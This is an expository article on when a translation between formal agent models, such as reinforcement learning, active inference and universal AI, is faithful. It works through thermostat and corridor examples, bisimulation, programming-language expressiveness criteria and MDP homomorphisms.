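# Translating one formal agent model into another: when the translation is faithful and what it preserves

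## What is a formal agent model, and what is being translated?

A formal agent model is a mathematical definition of something that receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control theory and neuroscience have developed several languages for writing such definitions. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects numerical reward. Universal AI studies an idealised agent meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, agents act so that their observations match the ones they prefer. Agent programming languages specify software through beliefs, goals and plans.

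Each of these languages is a formalism. A translation is a fixed rule that maps every agent or problem in one formalism (the source) to an agent or problem in another (the target). Authors often translate in passing, as when they call a reward function a description of "preferences" or treat a simple controller as if it maximised something. Such a translation may preserve the agent's behaviour but not its goal, or its goal but not how it computes.

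### The interaction loop

Most of these formalisms share a picture in which agent and environment take turns. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from an interface: a finite set A of actions and a finite set O of observations. At step t the agent emits an action aₜ and the environment answers with an observation oₜ₊₁. After t steps the exchange has produced a history,

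hₜ = a₀ o₁ a₁ o₂ … aₜ₋₁ oₜ.

An environment is a function e that gives the probability e(o | h, a) of each next observation o, given the history h and the latest action a. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. If each action tosses one of several biased coins, the chance of heads depends only on which coin the agent picked, not on the history. In a conversation, where the actions are messages, each reply depends on everything that came before.

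The agent's side of the loop is a policy, a function π that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes no distinction between an agent and its policy. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) makes explicit that a policy must also specify what the agent would do after histories that never occur. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every situation they meet and still have different policies.

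The loop itself does not determine which side is the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that swapping the sets A and O turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. An objective usually breaks this symmetry, and the formalisms differ in how they treat objectives.

### Rewards, histories and preferred outcomes

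The standard problem of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The environment has a set S of states, and the agent sees the current one. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that the state carries all the information that bears on the next reward and the next state, so it makes no difference how the environment reached s. The usual objective is the expected discounted reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

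In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent can't observe the state directly. It receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state, and it has to estimate the state from its history of actions and observations. This estimate is called a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states that the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. For example, a thermostat with an unreliable sensor has to estimate the room's temperature from noisy readings.

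Universal AI does not use environment states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lays out its setting, in which both the agent and the environment may use the complete history, and the environment sends a reward with each observation. The central example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Such an agent plans over possible continuations of its history, which multiply quickly. With two actions and three observations, there are already 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, histories of ten steps. Lu and colleagues note that Hutter's design sets computation aside, and they find it unclear how it could lead to practical agents. The design's advantage as a target for translation is that it places hardly any restriction on what an environment may be.

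Active inference replaces reward with preferred outcomes. The agent carries a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, which Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write as a POMDP. A second distribution, over observations alone, expresses how strongly the agent prefers each of them. If the environment happens to supply a reward, that reward is one more observation, and the agent may or may not have a preference about it. The agent then favours the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy, a sum of two terms: the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones and the expected ambiguity of the observations. (Active inference authors call an action sequence a "policy", which invites confusion with the function π.)

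Sajid and colleagues also convert utilities into preferences with the softmax function, which makes the preferred probability of an outcome o proportional to exp(U(o)), where U(o) is its utility. They concede that this makes the contrast between reward and preference false in one sense. But they hold that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward, because a maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while a matching agent spreads its time over outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

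*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) also criticizes reinforcement learning because the designer writes the reward function from outside the agent, so a standard agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward function is correct. Active inference only partly avoids this problem. Its preferences are part of the agent's own probabilistic model, so the agent can in principle learn them, but somebody still has to supply the preferences or the rule for learning them.

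### Problem, objective and procedure

These formalisms do not all define the same sort of thing. An MDP describes an environment and a reward, but no agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say this is typical of reinforcement learning, which has standard models of an environment but no standard model of an agent, and that a popular algorithm such as Q-learning is only one way an agent might work. An active inference model, by contrast, includes the agent's beliefs, preferences and method of choosing. Anyone translating reinforcement learning into active inference therefore has to decide what the translation rule will act on.

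Recent papers still leave open which part of one model should correspond to which part of another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, suggests that the elements of its theory could appear in a POMDP or an active inference agent as state variables, preferences, constraints, priors or policy factors. The choice matters because a preference changes what counts as success, a hard constraint removes actions however attractive they are, and a prior affects what the agent believes.

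The problem consists of the interface and the environment, that is, A, O and e. Translating it can mean replacing histories with states or changing what the agent and environment exchange. For example, in universal AI the reward is part of the percept, whereas Lu and colleagues compute it with a function r(h, a, o) and leave the observation as it is. Translating their convention into that of universal AI requires enlarging the observation set from O to pairs (o, r). A policy for the old histories is undefined on the new ones until we specify how it should treat the added rewards.

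The objective determines which policies are better than others. It may be discounted reward or closeness to a preferred distribution. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment and use it to define the designer's task. An agent can represent the utility function explicitly but does not have to.

The procedure is the agent's way of getting from a history to an action. In their paper on bounded agents, Abel and colleagues break it down into an internal state, an update rule and a choice rule. Writing m for the internal state, to keep it apart from the state of the environment, u for the update rule and c for the choice rule, their definition reads

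mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) and π(a | hₜ) = c(a | mₜ),

with a fixed starting state m₀ and finitely many possible values of m. The internal state takes in everything that can change inside the agent: memory, parameters, the weights of a neural network. A learning algorithm that appears to rewrite its own policy fits the same form, since u can do the rewriting. Abel and colleagues claim that this covers every agent built so far, provided it has no access to random bits.

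Many procedures can produce the same policy, but a given machine may have no procedure for some policies. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess. A program that searches the game tree to its end for the best move would run out of time long before it finished, so the policy it actually carries out is to lose on time. A translation may therefore map optimal policies to optimal policies and still give an engineer no information about a program that could run.

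### A thermostat built three ways

A thermostat illustrates all three parts. Its sensor reports that the room is cold, comfortable or hot, and its two actions are to switch the heater on or off. With the heater on, a cold room becomes comfortable, a comfortable room becomes hot, and a hot room stays hot. With the heater off, a hot room becomes comfortable and a cold room stays cold. A comfortable room with the heater off stays comfortable with probability 0.8 and becomes cold with probability 0.2. The room starts comfortable.

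The simplest design is a lookup table that heats if the last reading was cold and does not heat otherwise, including at the start. It has no model of the room and no representation of a goal.

A second design models the room as an MDP. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the next reading is comfortable and 0 otherwise, and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. It picks the action with the higher expected discounted reward, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards.

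A preference-matching design uses the same model of the room but has a preferred distribution over readings of 0.1 for cold, 0.8 for comfortable and 0.1 for hot. It looks one step ahead and picks the action whose predicted distribution over readings has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the preferred one. This divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the readings, where p is the predicted probability and q the preferred probability. Since the sensor reveals the state exactly, the ambiguity term of active inference is zero.

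| Last reading | Lookup table | Discounted reward: on / off | Divergence: on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | on | 8.47 / 7.63 | 0.22 / 2.30 |
| Comfortable | off | 7.63 / 8.31 | 2.30 / 0.14 |
| Hot | off | 7.63 / 8.47 | 2.30 / 0.22 |

In each row, the reward maximiser picks the action with the larger number and the matching agent picks the action with the smaller one, and both choose the action listed in the lookup table. All three designs therefore have the same policy, π(on | h) = 1 if the last reading in h is cold, and 0 otherwise. They agree after every history, including histories this room could never produce, so nobody could tell them apart just by feeding them readings and watching the heater.

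The designs behave differently when the problem changes. Suppose an engineer adds a third action, "hold", which keeps the room at its present reading with certainty, and includes it in the models of the two designs that have one. In a comfortable room, the reward maximiser now switches to "hold", which is worth 10, compared with 9.8 for "off". The matching agent still chooses "off" because its preferred distribution gives some probability to a cold room. "Off" has a one-in-five chance of leading to a cold room and a divergence of 0.14 from that distribution, while "hold" keeps the room comfortable for certain and has a divergence of 0.22.

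The softmax recipe still relates the two objectives. It turns a utility of 2.08 for comfortable and 0 for the other readings into the preferences 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. This utility is the original reward multiplied by a constant, which does not change any decision of a reward maximiser. The recipe therefore preserves the reward function up to a constant factor, but it preserves the agents' choices only when "hold" is unavailable.

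The lookup table also keeps choosing "off", but in its case this is because it has no entry for the new action. If the engineer instead rewires the heater so that "on" and "off" are swapped, and updates the models, the other two designs reverse their choices, while the table's choices stay the same.

### Where the question comes from

Attempts to describe different kinds of machine in one language go back to the automata theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Several authors had noticed that parts of the theory of sequential machines, which read a string of inputs one symbol at a time, resembled the theory of linear control systems. In *Minimal Realization of Machines in Closed Categories* (1972), Goguen sought a common setting for both theories in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. Arbib and Manes proposed a more flexible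 version in *Machines in a Category*, the title of both their 1974 expository paper and their 1980 research paper.

*Adjoint machines, state-behavior machines, and duality* (1975) described the dynamics of any machine as a map from F(Q) to Q, where Q is the collection of states and F is a functor, a rule that builds a new object out of Q in a uniform way. For a sequential machine, F(Q) consists of pairs of a state and an input symbol, and the map sends each pair to the next state. With another choice of F, the machine reads trees instead of strings and combines the states it reached on several branches into one. For a linear system, Q is a vector space and the maps are linear. The paper claimed the first integration of sequential machines, linear systems, nondeterministic automata and several other types.

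Arbib and Manes worked out a case where translating one kind of machine into another distorts it, even though a common language describes both. Any linear system that starts at rest can be read as an automaton. The automaton distinguishes the input string "0, 5" from the string "5", but the linear system treats them as the same, because a zero input at rest changes nothing. This difference is harmless for linear systems, whose reachable states form a subspace under either reading. When Brockett and Willsky replaced vector spaces with groups, they found that the reachable states need not form a subgroup, and they regarded this as pathological. Arbib and Manes attributed that verdict to a failure to distinguish two notions of reachability. Brockett and Willsky had computed reachability as one does for an automaton, but systems built from groups have their own notion of it, and the two can disagree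 outside the linear case.

The machines of the 1970s had states, inputs and outputs, but their definition assigned no value to any outcome. Agents also have objectives and beliefs, so a translation can lose more. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), a working paper that names "Machines in a Category" as its inspiration, addresses translation for reinforcement learning, universal AI, active inference and other designs. It points out that existing theories prove results inside their own formulation, such as the convergence of an algorithm, but do not explain how an agent from one formalism may be "translated, embedded, or approximated within another". This is fair as a remark about general theory, but partial answers exist for particular pairs of formalisms, including the softmax recipe, and each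 uses its own criterion for what has to stay the same.

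## What makes a translation faithful?

The softmax recipe preserved the thermostat's reward, but it didn't preserve the thermostat's choices once "hold" was available. Whether such a translation is faithful depends on what it was meant to preserve. Before comparing possible standards of faithfulness, we need a way to connect two agents that may have different sets of actions and observations.

Suppose source agents use the action set A and the observation set O, while target agents use A′ and O′. A translation of agents then consists of a map T that assigns a target agent T(π) to each source agent π, an encoder enc that turns source observations into target observations, and a decoder dec that turns target actions into source actions. Together, these let T(π) run in π's environment. When the environment produces an observation o, T(π) receives enc(o) and outputs an action a′, and the environment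 receives dec(a′).

In the simplest case, the decoder only renames actions, pairing each target action with exactly one source action. Every source history h then has a single counterpart h′. For example, a target thermostat might read 0, 1 and 2 where the source reads cold, comfortable and hot, and open or close a relay where the source switches the heater off or on. The source history "off, comfortable, off, cold" then becomes "open, 1, open, 0". A translation of problems is similar, but it maps an environment and its objective to another environment and objective, and then pairs the policies of the two.

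### The standards and their logical order

| Standard | What has to hold | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Equal action probabilities after every history | Equal expected reward in every source environment, for any reward computed from the history |
| Same optimal policies | A policy is optimal in the source exactly when its counterpart is optimal in the target | Preservation of optimality |
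| Same ranking | One policy does at least as well as another in the source exactly when its counterpart does in the target | Same optimal policies, if every target policy has a source counterpart |
| Matching internal states | A map between memory states respects every update and every choice | Same behaviour |
| Preserved composition | Translating a whole agent gives the same result as translating its parts and joining them | None of the others |
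| Bounded cost | T(π) needs at most a stated multiple of π's time and memory | None of the others |
| Approximation | Action probabilities differ by at most ε after every history | A bound on the loss of reward |

The translated agent behaves the same as the original when T(π)(a′ | h′) = π(a | h) for every history h and action a. The probability of a history is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's observation probabilities. If the action probabilities are equal, the history probabilities are too, and so is the expected value of any reward computed from the history.

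A single choice among three actions, x, y and z, shows how the standards for objectives differ. Suppose the actions' rewards are 1, 1 and 0 in the source and 1, 0 and 0 in the target. The target's only optimal action, x, is also optimal in the source, so the translation preserves optimality. But y is optimal only in the source, so the two models have different sets of optimal policies.

If the source instead pays 1, 0.4 and 0 for x, y and z, and the target pays 1, 0 and 0.4, x is the only optimal action in both, but the rankings differ. If x were unavailable, the best action would be y in the source and z in the target. Even two models that rank the actions the same way can rank policies differently. Payoffs of 1, 0.4 and 0 put the actions in the same order as payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that tosses a fair coin between x and z earns 0.5 on average under either, which is better than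 choosing y when y pays 0.4 but worse when y pays 0.9.

Preserving an objective by any of these standards doesn't determine what a particular agent does, because two optimal agents may break a tie differently. Agents can also behave the same way while having different objectives, as the reward-maximising thermostat and the preference-matching one did in their original room.

### Matching internal states

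An agent's procedure consists of an update rule u for its internal state m and a choice rule c. To compare two procedures step by step, we need a function f from the source agent's internal states to the target agent's. It has to send the starting state to the starting state, and the choice probabilities at m and f(m) have to agree. It also has to make the following square commute, which means that both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner give the same result:

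```
        m  ──── u(·, a, o) ────▶  next m
        │                           │
        f                           f
        ▼                           ▼
       f(m) ── u′(·, a′, o′) ──▶  next f(m)
```

The square commutes when f(u(m, a, o)) = u′(f(m), a′, o′), where o′ = enc(o). This means that updating the source agent and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state and then updating the target agent. If this holds for every state, action and observation, the two agents remain in matching states forever and behave the same.

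A function can be too restrictive, since several states of one system may correspond to several states of another, so bisimulation uses a relation instead. A transition system has a set of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and input. A bisimulation between two systems is a set of pairs (p, q), with p from the first system and q from the second, such that p and q have the same output and, for every input, each state that p can move to is paired in the set with some state that q can move to, and vice versa. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains their pair of starting states.

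Suppose a lamp has three states, one dark (d) and two bright (b₁ and b₂). Pressing its switch takes d to b₁ and either bright state to d. Waiting leaves d unchanged but swaps b₁ and b₂. A simpler lamp has one dark state D and one bright state B. Pressing its switch swaps D and B, and waiting leaves both unchanged. Checking each input shows that the pairs (d, D), (b₁, B) and (b₂, B) form a bisimulation.

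Suppose a fault makes a press have no effect in b₂. A press still takes B to the dark state but leaves b₂ bright, so (b₂, B) is no longer an admissible pair. That rules out (b₁, B), because waiting takes b₁ to b₂. This in turn rules out (d, D), because a press takes d to b₁, so no admissible pairs remain even though the fault is two steps away from the dark state.

If two agents update their states without randomness, bisimulation requires only that they behave the same. We can treat the choice probabilities in each state as its output, and pair the states that the agents reach after the same history. If the agents behave the same, paired states have the same output, and the same action and observation lead to another pair. A lookup table and a planner with the same policy are therefore bisimilar.

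The commuting square sometimes can. Suppose a planning thermostat doesn't know how often a comfortable room turns cold with the heater off. It counts the n times it has tried this and the k times the room turned cold, and estimates the probability as p = (k + 1)/(n + 2). It stops counting at n = 1,000 to keep its memory finite. At every step it maximises discounted reward as if p were the true probability. In a comfortable room, "off" is better than "on" by

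(1 − p)(1 − γ)(1 + γV),

where V is the value of a comfortable room under the estimate. Since p is always below 1, this is always positive. In a cold or hot room the estimate makes no difference to the choice. The planner therefore has exactly the same policy as the table that heats when the last reading was cold, whatever it learns.

The table's internal state is a reading r, and the planner's is a triple (r, k, n). The function that sends (r, k, n) to r makes the square commute, so this translation from the planner to the table meets the standard, even though it discards the planner's estimates. No function works in the opposite direction, because it would have to send one table state to two planner states. After one "off" and another comfortable reading, the table returns to its starting state, but the planner has moved from (comfortable, 0, 0) to (comfortable, 0, 1). Preserving the planner's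 estimates requires a further condition, for example that f sends different states to different states.

### Composition, cost and error

An agent may consist of parts, such as a filter that smooths the sensor's readings and a controller that acts on the filter's output. A translation preserves composition if translating the filter and the controller separately, and then connecting them, gives the same agent as translating the whole. If it also translates parts that do nothing into parts that do nothing, category theory calls it a functor. Preserving composition guarantees very little by itself, since a rule that replaces every part with a plain wire also does so. Similarly, De los Riscos and colleagues separate an architecture's workflow from the knowledge inside its modules, because two agents may perceive, infer, act and update in the same order but use completely different methods at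 each stage.

Agents that behave identically can also differ in the computing resources they need. A short planning program may have the same policy as a table that lists a choice for every history. Translating the program into the table preserves every choice but takes far more memory.

An approximate translation allows some error. A convenient measure is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two agents' probabilities. If this is at most ε after every history, one can run both agents with shared randomness so that they agree for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.01, the chance that they have parted is at most 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Discounting limits the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected discounted rewards differ by at most

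ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))),

which is 0.92 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. For translations of problems the error bound applies to values instead. If no policy's value changes by more than δ, the target's best policy falls at most 2δ short of the best in the source, but policies with closer values than that may change places in the ranking.

### When the encoder does all the work

So far the encoder and decoder have mostly renamed things. If they can be arbitrary functions of the history, then every agent embeds in every other. The decoder can ignore the target agent's output, compute what the source agent π would do after the current history, and send that action to the environment. The resulting behaviour matches π's exactly, whatever the target agent is. An embedding must also map different source agents to different target agents, but this can be done by giving each copy of the target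 agent an unused memory cell that holds a different number. The encoder can also make the embedding trivial, by computing π's next action and passing it as an observation to a target agent that only repeats its input.

One remedy is to fix a single encoder and decoder for a whole class of agents before anyone picks π, so that the decoder can't simply contain π. Suppose one source thermostat heats when it is cold and another heats when it is hot. If both are translated into the same target policy, the shared decoder gives them the same behaviour and so gets at least one of them wrong. But fixing the encoder and decoder doesn't help if the target's actions can be long strings, because T(π) can then answer every observation with π's source code, and a fixed decoder can run that code on the history. Every source agent that is a computer program passes this test, even though the target agent only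 repeats the source code.

Requiring a translation to work part by part doesn't rule out the recitation either, because a compound agent's source code is its parts' code joined by fixed text. The requirement does rule out translating planners into lookup tables. An engineer can replace a planner's model without changing its objective or search method, but each row of the table depends on all three together, so no separate part of the table corresponds to the model.

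Limiting what the encoder and decoder can compute excludes the interpreter. Suppose the encoder receives only the latest observation and the decoder only renames actions. A thermostat that heats after two cold readings in a row then no longer embeds in an agent that repeats its input, because the encoder must send the same symbol for every cold reading. The simple table still embeds, because the encoder can send "on" for cold and "off" for anything else, but the encoder alone then determines every action. A uniform rule closes this gap if the class also contains a thermostat that heats only when the reading is hot, since the shared encoder must then send a different symbol for each of the three readings.

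Strict limits on the encoder also exclude translations that most people would accept. For example, an agent designed for an MDP over belief states can run in a POMDP only if the encoder maintains the belief state, which takes memory and computation. One can allow such encoders, count their memory and computation as part of the target agent's, and report how much they use.

### Felleisen's test for programming languages

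Programming language theorists faced the same difficulty earlier. Almost every general-purpose language can compute every computable function, so this criterion separates hardly any of them. In *On the expressive power of programming languages*, Felleisen (1991) instead asked how much of a program one has to rewrite when a construct is removed.

Take a language L and a smaller language L′ that lacks some construct F. L′ can express F if there is a computable translation φ from L to L′ that satisfies three conditions:

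- φ turns complete programs into complete programs.
- φ leaves the constructs of L′ in place and translates only what is inside them.
- A program terminates exactly when its translation does.

Felleisen calls F macro-expressible if φ also replaces each use of F by a fixed template, filled with the translations of F's parts. For example, the loop "repeat s until e" becomes "s; while not e do s" for any s and e.

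The template condition rules out some translations that would otherwise work. Some typed languages have a "let" construct that names an expression and allows each use of the name to have a different type. Felleisen shows that a simpler typed language can express this construct by copying the expression into every place where its name occurs. No fixed template can do this, because the translation has to look inside the body of the "let" to find those places.

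Felleisen proves that no template exists by using two program fragments that are equivalent in L′, meaning that no surrounding L′ program can make one terminate and the other not. If adding F to L′ allows a surrounding program to terminate with one fragment but not the other, L′ cannot macro-express F. If it could, replacing each F in that program with its template would give an L′ program that still distinguished the fragments, which contradicts their equivalence.

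The same paper compares two ways of calling a function. Call-by-value evaluates the argument first, while call-by-name passes it unevaluated. In a language with only call-by-value, a function that calls its argument on an endless computation is equivalent to one that loops forever, because neither ever returns. If call-by-name is added, the argument can be a function that discards the endless computation without running it, so the first function can return while the second still loops. Call-by-value therefore can't macro-express call-by-name.

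The thermostat's "hold" action is a different case. Adding it separated two designs that had agreed, but they had agreed only in one particular room. Felleisen's equivalence covers every surrounding program, and its counterpart for agent designs would cover every problem one could give them. By that standard, the reward maximiser and the preference matcher were never equivalent. They already behave differently in another room with only two actions, one that keeps the room comfortable for certain and one that has a 0.2 probability of leaving it cold.

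Felleisen also proved that adding the same construct to two languages can change their relative expressiveness. On their own, neither call-by-name nor call-by-value can express the other. If we add to both a construct that evaluates two expressions in order and discards the first result, call-by-name can force the evaluation of an argument and so imitate call-by-value, while call-by-value becomes no more expressive. The same could happen to agent formalisms if we gave both memory or a source of random bits, so a claim that one contains another should specify what facilities they share.

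A weaker notion requires only that the translation terminate whenever the original does. Felleisen's conference paper of the same title illustrates it with an "if" built from functions, which may return a result where the built-in "if" would report an error. In agent terms, the translated agent would act where the original would get stuck, and whether this is harmless depends on the action.

### Gorla's criteria for communicating processes

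Felleisen's method compares a language with an extension of itself. Agent formalisms usually have no such common core, and neither do many process calculi, which are small formal languages for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Earlier researchers had compared them by distinct and often incompatible criteria, according to van Glabbeek, in *On the Validity of Encodings of the Synchronous in the Asynchronous π-calculus*, who describes Daniele Gorla's definition of a valid encoding as widely accepted. *Comparing Process Calculi Using Encodings* (2019) divides Gorla's five criteria into two structural and three semantic ones:

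- Compositionality: a fixed context, filled with the translated parts, translates each way of combining processes.
- Name invariance: the translation doesn't depend on which names the source program happens to use for its channels.
- Operational correspondence: the translation can imitate every source computation, and every computation of the translation belongs to the imitation of some source computation.
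- Divergence reflection: the translation runs forever only if the source program can.
- Success sensitiveness: a source program can reach a designated success state exactly when its translation can.

The success state makes it possible to compare languages that have no observable actions in common. Operational correspondence is close to the commuting square, but it compares target programs only up to an equivalence, so harmless leftovers of a computation don't affect the comparison.

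The choice of that equivalence can also make results trivial. Peters and van Glabbeek (2015), in *Analysing and Comparing Encodability Criteria*, note that every translation satisfies operational correspondence if the chosen relation on target programs relates everything to everything. They find the same weakness in full abstraction, an older criterion that requires two source programs to be equivalent exactly when their translations are. Any translation meets this criterion if source equivalence is defined as equivalence of the translations. For example, a translation that maps every agent to the same target agent would pass if all source agents counted as equivalent. Gorla and Nestmann (2014), in *Full abstraction for expressiveness*, conclude that full abstraction is worth having but not informative enough by itself, and that nobody has found a principle for deciding which equivalences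 to admit. Anyone translating agent models should at least choose the equivalence before the translation.

Peters and van Glabbeek also proved, and checked by computer, that if the relation on target programs is a bisimulation and a preorder, the ordinary version of operational correspondence makes every source program bisimilar to its translation. Gorla's weaker version allows the translation to pass through intermediate states that match no source state. For example, a source program may pick one of three options in a single step, while its translation first rules out one option and later decides between the other two.

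A translation can satisfy several criteria separately without any one relation satisfying them all. In a counterexample by Peters and van Glabbeek, the source has a state s₁ that can step to itself or move to s₂, where it stops. The target has three states: t₁ moves to t₃, t₃ repeats forever, and t₂ stops. The translation sends s₁ to t₁ and s₂ to t₂, and the chosen relation counts t₃ as a match for t₂. Operational correspondence holds, and so does divergence reflection, since s₁ can run forever just as t₁ does. Yet when the source moves from s₁ to s₂ and stops, the target can only move from t₁ to t₃, where it never stops.

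### An environment that answers back

Gorla's criteria cover programs that take steps on their own, but an agent needs an observation from its environment before it can make its next move. To apply the criteria, we have to translate the agent and its environment together and compare the original closed loop with the translated one.

Success sensitiveness is too crude when success is probabilistic. A policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.001 and one that does so with probability 0.999 can both succeed, so the criterion doesn't distinguish them. For a translation to be faithful, the original agent and its translation need equal probabilities of success, or equal expected rewards if success comes in degrees.

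Whether a translation is fully abstract also depends on which contexts are considered. Gorla and Nestmann compare an encoding to a compiler, whose output follows its own protocol. Other programs in the target language may ignore that protocol and so distinguish translations of equivalent source programs. Researchers therefore often prove full abstraction only for contexts that are themselves translations.

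The same choice arises when a translation moves a reward that the agent used to compute into the percept it receives. Suppose a lookup table and a learning program have the same policy in the source, and after translation the table ignores the added reward while the learner uses it. They still act alike in every translated environment, because the reward there is the one the learner would have computed. But they can act differently in a target environment that rewards cold rooms. A result about translated environments is enough to establish that one formalism contains the problems of another, but predicting how a translated agent will behave in the target's other environments requires a stronger result.

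Intermediate states also matter more for agents. Suppose a robot chooses between left, right and straight ahead in one step, and its translation first rules out left and then decides between the other two. If the environment waits for the final choice, the delay is harmless. If it doesn't, an obstacle may block the other two paths after the translation has ruled out left, at a point when the original robot could still turn left.

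## When can a simpler decision process replace a more detailed one?

Translation is best understood when both models are MDPs. Suppose a warehouse robot's MDP includes the colour of every box in its state, although colour affects neither the robot's movements nor its rewards. Deleting colour from the state produces a much smaller MDP. An engineer who solves the smaller MDP wants to know whether its optimal policy is also optimal in the original, and how much reward that policy can lose if colour does matter slightly.

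### Merging states

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted algorithms for shrinking automata to this problem. Givan, Dean and Greig later compared several notions of state equivalence and, according to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, found stochastic bisimulation the most appropriate. It extends bisimulation for transition systems to rewards and probabilities. An equivalence relation on states is a stochastic bisimulation if any two related states s and t satisfy, for every action a and every equivalence class C,

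R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a).

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state lies in C. Related states may lead to different individual states, as long as they lead to each class with the same total probability. An algorithm can find the coarsest such relation by starting with all states in a single class and repeatedly splitting classes whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching each class. This takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations.

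Action labels limit which states bisimulation can merge. For example, suppose a corridor has five cells with a goal in the middle. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the agent stays at the goal after reaching it.

| Cell | "left" leads to | "right" leads to | Distance from goal | Action toward goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | far | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 (reward 1) | near | right |
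| 3 (goal) | 3 | 3 | at goal | none needed |
| 4 | 3 (reward 1) | 5 | near | left |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | far | left |

Bisimulation merges none of the five cells, although the two halves are mirror images and three cells should be enough. The action "right" gives a reward of 1 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 4, which separates those two cells from each other and from the rest. The other three cells also fall into separate classes, because cell 1 can reach cell 2's class, cell 5 can reach cell 4's class, and cell 3 can reach neither.

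### Relabelling actions and lifting policies

MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran and Barto introduced, solve this by relabelling actions state by state. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general theory of abstraction on them. A homomorphism consists of a function f from the original states onto the abstract states and, for each state s, a function gₛ from the original actions onto the abstract actions. For every s, a and abstract state y, they have to satisfy

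R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a) and P̄(y | f(s), gₛ(a)) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all s′ with f(s′) = y,

where the bars mark the abstract MDP, called the image. If every gₛ leaves the labels unchanged, the construction reduces to bisimulation, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes.

In the corridor, f maps cells 1 and 5 to "far", cells 2 and 4 to "near", and cell 3 to "goal". The abstract actions are "toward" and "away". In cells 1 and 2, gₛ maps "right" to "toward" and "left" to "away", and in cells 4 and 5 it does the opposite. Either assignment works at the goal, since both actions do the same thing there.

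An optimal policy of the image always yields an optimal policy of the original. The proof uses the Bellman equation, in which the optimal value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected optimal value of the next state.

1. Write V̄\* for the optimal value function of the image. At the abstract state f(s), the Bellman equation gives V̄\*(f(s)) as the maximum, over abstract actions b, of R̄(f(s), b) + γ Σ P̄(y | f(s), b) V̄\*(y), where the sum runs over abstract states y.
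2. Every abstract action b equals gₛ(a) for some original action a, so we can maximise over a instead and write gₛ(a) for b.
3. The homomorphism conditions turn R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) into R(s, a), and the sum over abstract states into Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̄\*(f(s′)), which runs over the original states s′.
4. The function that assigns V̄\*(f(s)) to s therefore satisfies the original MDP's Bellman equation. With γ < 1 that equation has only one solution, so V̄\*(f(s)) = V\*(s).
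5. In each state s, choose an action a for which gₛ(a) is the image's optimal action at f(s). This a attains the maximum in the original equation, and a policy that does so in every state is optimal.

With γ = 0.9, "near" has value 1 and "far" has value 0.9, and the corresponding cells have the same values. The optimal abstract policy always plays "toward", which lifts to "right" in cells 1 and 2 and "left" in cells 4 and 5. Step 2 fails if the image has an action with no corresponding original action. For example, an abstract "jump" from "far" directly to the goal would raise the value of "far" to 1, but no policy can achieve that value from cell 1.

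*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a homomorphism into a state abstraction and a decoder that adapts the action interface. In the corridor, the decoder's output must depend on which side of the goal the agent is on, so a decoder that only renames actions would not work. The translation makes planning easier, but the agent still has to tell all five cells apart when it acts.

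*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for homomorphisms that leave actions unchanged, every abstract policy, optimal or not, has the same value as its lift. Abstract policies therefore rank in the same order as their lifts, but some original policies have no counterpart in the abstract model, such as one that approaches the goal from the left and avoids it from the right. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the stricter standard of "same optimal policies".

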